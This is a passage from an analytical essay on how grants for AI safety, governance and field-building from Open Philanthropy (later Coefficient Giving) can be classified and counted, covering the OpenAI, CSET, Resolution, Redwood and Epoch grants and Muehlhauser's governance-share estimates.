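The grant's purpose spans all three categories. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with a broader proposal, under which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work jointly with one other member. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, and less from the money. Karnofsky planned to argue for alignment research and for intensive analysis of future policy problems. Because of OpenAI's importance, Open Philanthropy also thought the partnership was a good way to pursue field-building, which in much of its other AI work meant building a field that could react to many possible futures. But most of OpenAI's own work was research to advance the state of the art in AI, which belongs in none of the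 three categories.

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is easier to classify and received even more. In January 2019 it got $55 million over five years to start up, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Open Philanthropy said the grant was large partly because a new centre needs a long commitment. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that Open Philanthropy recommended over $200 million across all its causes in 2019, so this AI policy grant could have been as much as a quarter of that year's total.

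The CSET grant alone is larger than the 80,000 Hours estimate of $40 million for 2019, which *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites. The estimate must exclude the grant or include only part of it, perhaps one year's worth.

Open Philanthropy gave CSET two more grants in 2021: $8 million in January and $38.92 million over three years in August. CSET reported the August grant as $42 million and its total funding for 2019 to 2025 as more than $100 million. Open Philanthropy's entries for its three CSET grants add up to $101.9 million, or about $105 million with CSET's figure for August. Both sums are consistent with CSET's reported total, so it doesn't settle which August figure is right. The $3 million difference is small relative to the grant but more than ten times the median AI safety grant.

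CSET also does some field-building. One of its founding goals was to prepare staff and students for policy jobs, and former staff have gone on to the National Security Council and Congress. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grants, has also described building institutions as a way of building the field, and launching a think tank would count under that description. Still, governance is the natural category for CSET, and Muehlhauser put it there.

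### The 2026 grants

Most of the grants over $20 million that the funder has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026, according to Coefficient Giving. The three largest AI grants it has described come to about $298 million, or nearly 30% of the $1 billion it expects to commit to AI this year:

| Grantee | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | Not stated | – |
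| Redwood Research | Over $70 million | 2 years | Over $35 million |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | 3 years | About $23 million |

The grant to Resolution, which Geoffrey Irving leads, is larger than the technical team's total for 2025. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to the week of 10 July, about a month after Resolution began, and quotes Alexander Berger calling the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Since it was announced in July, the grant is probably not part of the $352 million that Coefficient Giving committed in August.

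Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the research needs. If Coefficient Giving counts the full $160 million as committed in 2026 and the conditions aren't met, that year's technical total will be $52 million too high. The base also includes a small budget for Resolution to fund outside alignment research and shared infrastructure for the research community. The largest technical grant therefore contains some field-building, though Resolution doesn't give the amount.

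Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, is clearly technical. Epoch AI is harder to classify because it runs benchmarks, which are technical work, but also collects data on where AI is heading and is adding programmes on the economics of AI, which are closer to governance. A count by team would probably put it under governance, because Muehlhauser helped recommend the grant. Technical research gets 77% of the money in the three grants if Epoch counts as governance, and all of it if Epoch counts as technical. The MIT grant for research on AI trends was hard to classify in the 2022 figures for the same reason, but Epoch's grant is about five times as large.

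### When several years' money lands in one year

Counting a multi-year grant entirely in the year of its award changes that year's shares as well as its total. Take OpenAI's $30 million, which Open Philanthropy promised as $10 million a year for three years. Counted in full, it makes up 75% of the $40 million for 2017. Counted as it fell due, it adds only $10 million to 2017, the year's AI total drops to $20 million, and OpenAI's share falls to 50%. The share of the three technical grants doubles, from 16% to about a third, although their amount hasn't changed. The remaining $20 million moves to 2018 and 2019, where it enlarges the AI total by $10 million a year without any new decision by the funder. (This leaves the other 2017 grants undivided. Some of them may have covered several years too.)

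Counting a grant's full amount at once shows what the funder decided in a given year, while spreading it over several years shows roughly what grantees had to spend. Both methods are valid, but the first is misleading if read as a measure of available funds. In the year after a very large governance grant, the funder can seem to have lost interest in governance when the grantee is still spending the money.

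CSET's $101.9 million for 2019 to 2025 averages about $14.6 million a year, more than the $11.1 million total for all governance grants in the 2022 list. Adding one average year of CSET funding to that list would raise governance from 15% to about 30% of the AI money. This is only a partial correction, because a full one would also include earlier technical grants, such as the five-year award to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and remove the later years of grants made in 2022. Still, the low governance figure for 2022 is weak evidence of low governance spending.

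The published grant terms are only a rough guide to spending. CSET's original grant was meant to last five years, but Open Philanthropy added funding after two years and again a few months later. Muehlhauser wrote in 2020 that governance spending varied greatly from year to year, depending on staff time and which opportunities arose. An average over several years is therefore more reliable than any single year's figure, as long as no single grant dominates the period.

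### Muehlhauser's estimates

Changing the accounting period does nothing for a grant that supports two kinds of work at once. In 2020 Muehlhauser tried to deal with such grants by estimating what fraction of each one went to governance. The table, which Open Philanthropy published in a footnote to an essay on its governance grants, covers all 37 grants to date that staff had made at least partly for their effect on AI governance. Grouped by period, the estimates look like this:

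| Estimated share for governance | 2015–2019 | 2020 | Total | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 8 | 14 | 22 | CSET, the Wilson Center, scholarships |
| 35% to 90% | 4 | 0 | 4 | OpenAI, AI Impacts, the Electronic Frontier Foundation |
| Under 35% | 8 | 3 | 11 | 80,000 Hours, the Future of Life Institute |

Eight of the 20 grants made before 2020 went almost entirely to governance, compared with 14 of the 17 made in 2020. Open Philanthropy seems to have moved from supporting broad organisations that did some governance work to funding governance projects directly. The table can't show whether governance funding grew relative to technical research, because it leaves out grants that had no governance aim.

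Muehlhauser called the fractions "just guesses", chose the cut-offs for convenience and noted that the estimates had no official role in budgeting. The imprecision hardly matters for most of the 37 grants. For example, between $49.5 million and $55 million of CSET's $55 million grant counts as governance.

If 35% to 90% of the OpenAI grant counts as governance, that is $10.5 million to $27 million, or between 26% and 68% of all the AI money in 2017. If the rest of the grant counts as technical, it and the three technical awards make up between 24% and 65% of the year's total. Either category could therefore be the larger one, even when the funder's own staff do the sorting.

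The range is also surprising, because it implies that at least a third of the grant supported governance at an organisation that mostly did AI research. Muehlhauser was probably thinking more of what Open Philanthropy hoped to get from the partnership, including the board seat, than of OpenAI's budget. An estimate based on the budget would likely be much lower.

The same approach gives a rough sense of how much the classification of Epoch AI matters. The most similar organisation in the 2020 table is probably AI Impacts, which is known for a survey on when AI will outperform people. Muehlhauser put both of AI Impacts' grants in the middle band. If that band applied to Epoch's $68 million, between $24 million and $61 million would count as governance. The two organisations differ, so this only indicates scale, but the $37 million gap between those figures is larger than all but a handful of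 grants in the funder's history.

This scheme has no separate category for field-building, since it only distinguishes governance from "other kinds of work". As a result, field-building grants appear at opposite ends of the table. The scholarships are above 90% because they were for people going into AI governance. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, is under 35% because most of its work is on other subjects.

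### Five grants sorted two ways

Whether training belongs with its subject or in a category of its own is the choice that changes the split most. Five grants show how much:

| Grant | Amount | By subject | By activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, general support | $2,995,207 | Governance | Governance |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 programme | $732,631 | Technical | Field-building |
| FAR AI, FAR Futures | $1,800,000 | Field-building | Field-building |
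| Center for AI Safety, general support | $1,866,559 | Technical | Technical |
| Oxford, technical AI governance programme | About $5,423,018 | Governance | Field-building |

All five grants could arguably count as field-building. According to Good Ventures, GovAI does research and helps build the community of governance researchers. Open Philanthropy describes MATS as an educational seminar and research programme, with mentors in both governance and technical fields. FAR Futures consists of events and outreach for safety research and governance, according to Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building*. The Center for AI Safety works on research, field-building and advocacy, and Open Philanthropy gave it an "exit grant" to cover about a year of operations. The Oxford programme, which Open Philanthropy funded for four years, supports postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and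 visiting faculty doing technical analysis for AI governance.

The five grants total $12.8 million, and the two methods divide it as follows:

| Category | By subject | By activity |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | 20% | 15% |
| AI governance | 66% | 23% |
| Field-building | 14% | 62% |

Grants can defensibly be sorted by subject (the problems the money is meant to help with) or by activity (what the grantee does with it). A stipend for a governance researcher at Oxford could count as governance or field-building, because the researcher is producing governance research while learning to do it.

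Most of the difference comes from the Oxford programme. Moving that grant alone raises field-building from 14% to 56%, and moving MATS as well adds six percentage points. The Oxford programme could also count as technical, given the kind of analysis it supports, which would make the technical share 63%.

Field-building's share depends on the rule used to classify the grants. Open Philanthropy put MATS and FAR Futures under capacity building and the other three under AI, which would make field-building 20%. Dividing each grant equally among the kinds of work it most obviously supports raises that to about 55%. This counts half of each grant to GovAI, MATS and Oxford as field-building, along with a third of the Center for AI Safety's and all of FAR Futures'. Equal division is as much a guess as Muehlhauser's fractions, and GovAI may well spend far more on research than on building a community.

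These five grants illustrate the problem, but they are harder to classify than most, so neither 14% nor 62% is an estimate for the whole portfolio. Many grants fit clearly into one category. For example, a University of Texas project on AI safety and computational complexity theory is technical research, and an initiative on export controls for AI chips is governance.

Even so, the ambiguous grants can account for much of the money. In one Open Philanthropy list that includes grants from early 2025, the 24 entries with amounts total $27.9 million. The four largest are the Oxford programme, general support for Epoch AI and for GovAI, and a grant to MIT for research on AI trends. Each fits at least two categories, and together they make up 58% of that total. One list proves little about other years, but it suggests the difficulty isn't confined to a few odd cases.

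More informative titles would help only a little. The same list has a separate grant of $441,613 for field-building at GovAI, which is easy to classify. But that is 13% of the money GovAI received in the list, and GovAI's general support also pays for some community-building. FAR.AI also combines research and field-building. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments from several funders, including Coefficient Giving, to expand both. FAR Futures is easy to classify only because Open Philanthropy funded it as a separate project. Grantees decide how to divide general support, often after the award, so an outsider would need a grantee's budget to know the split.
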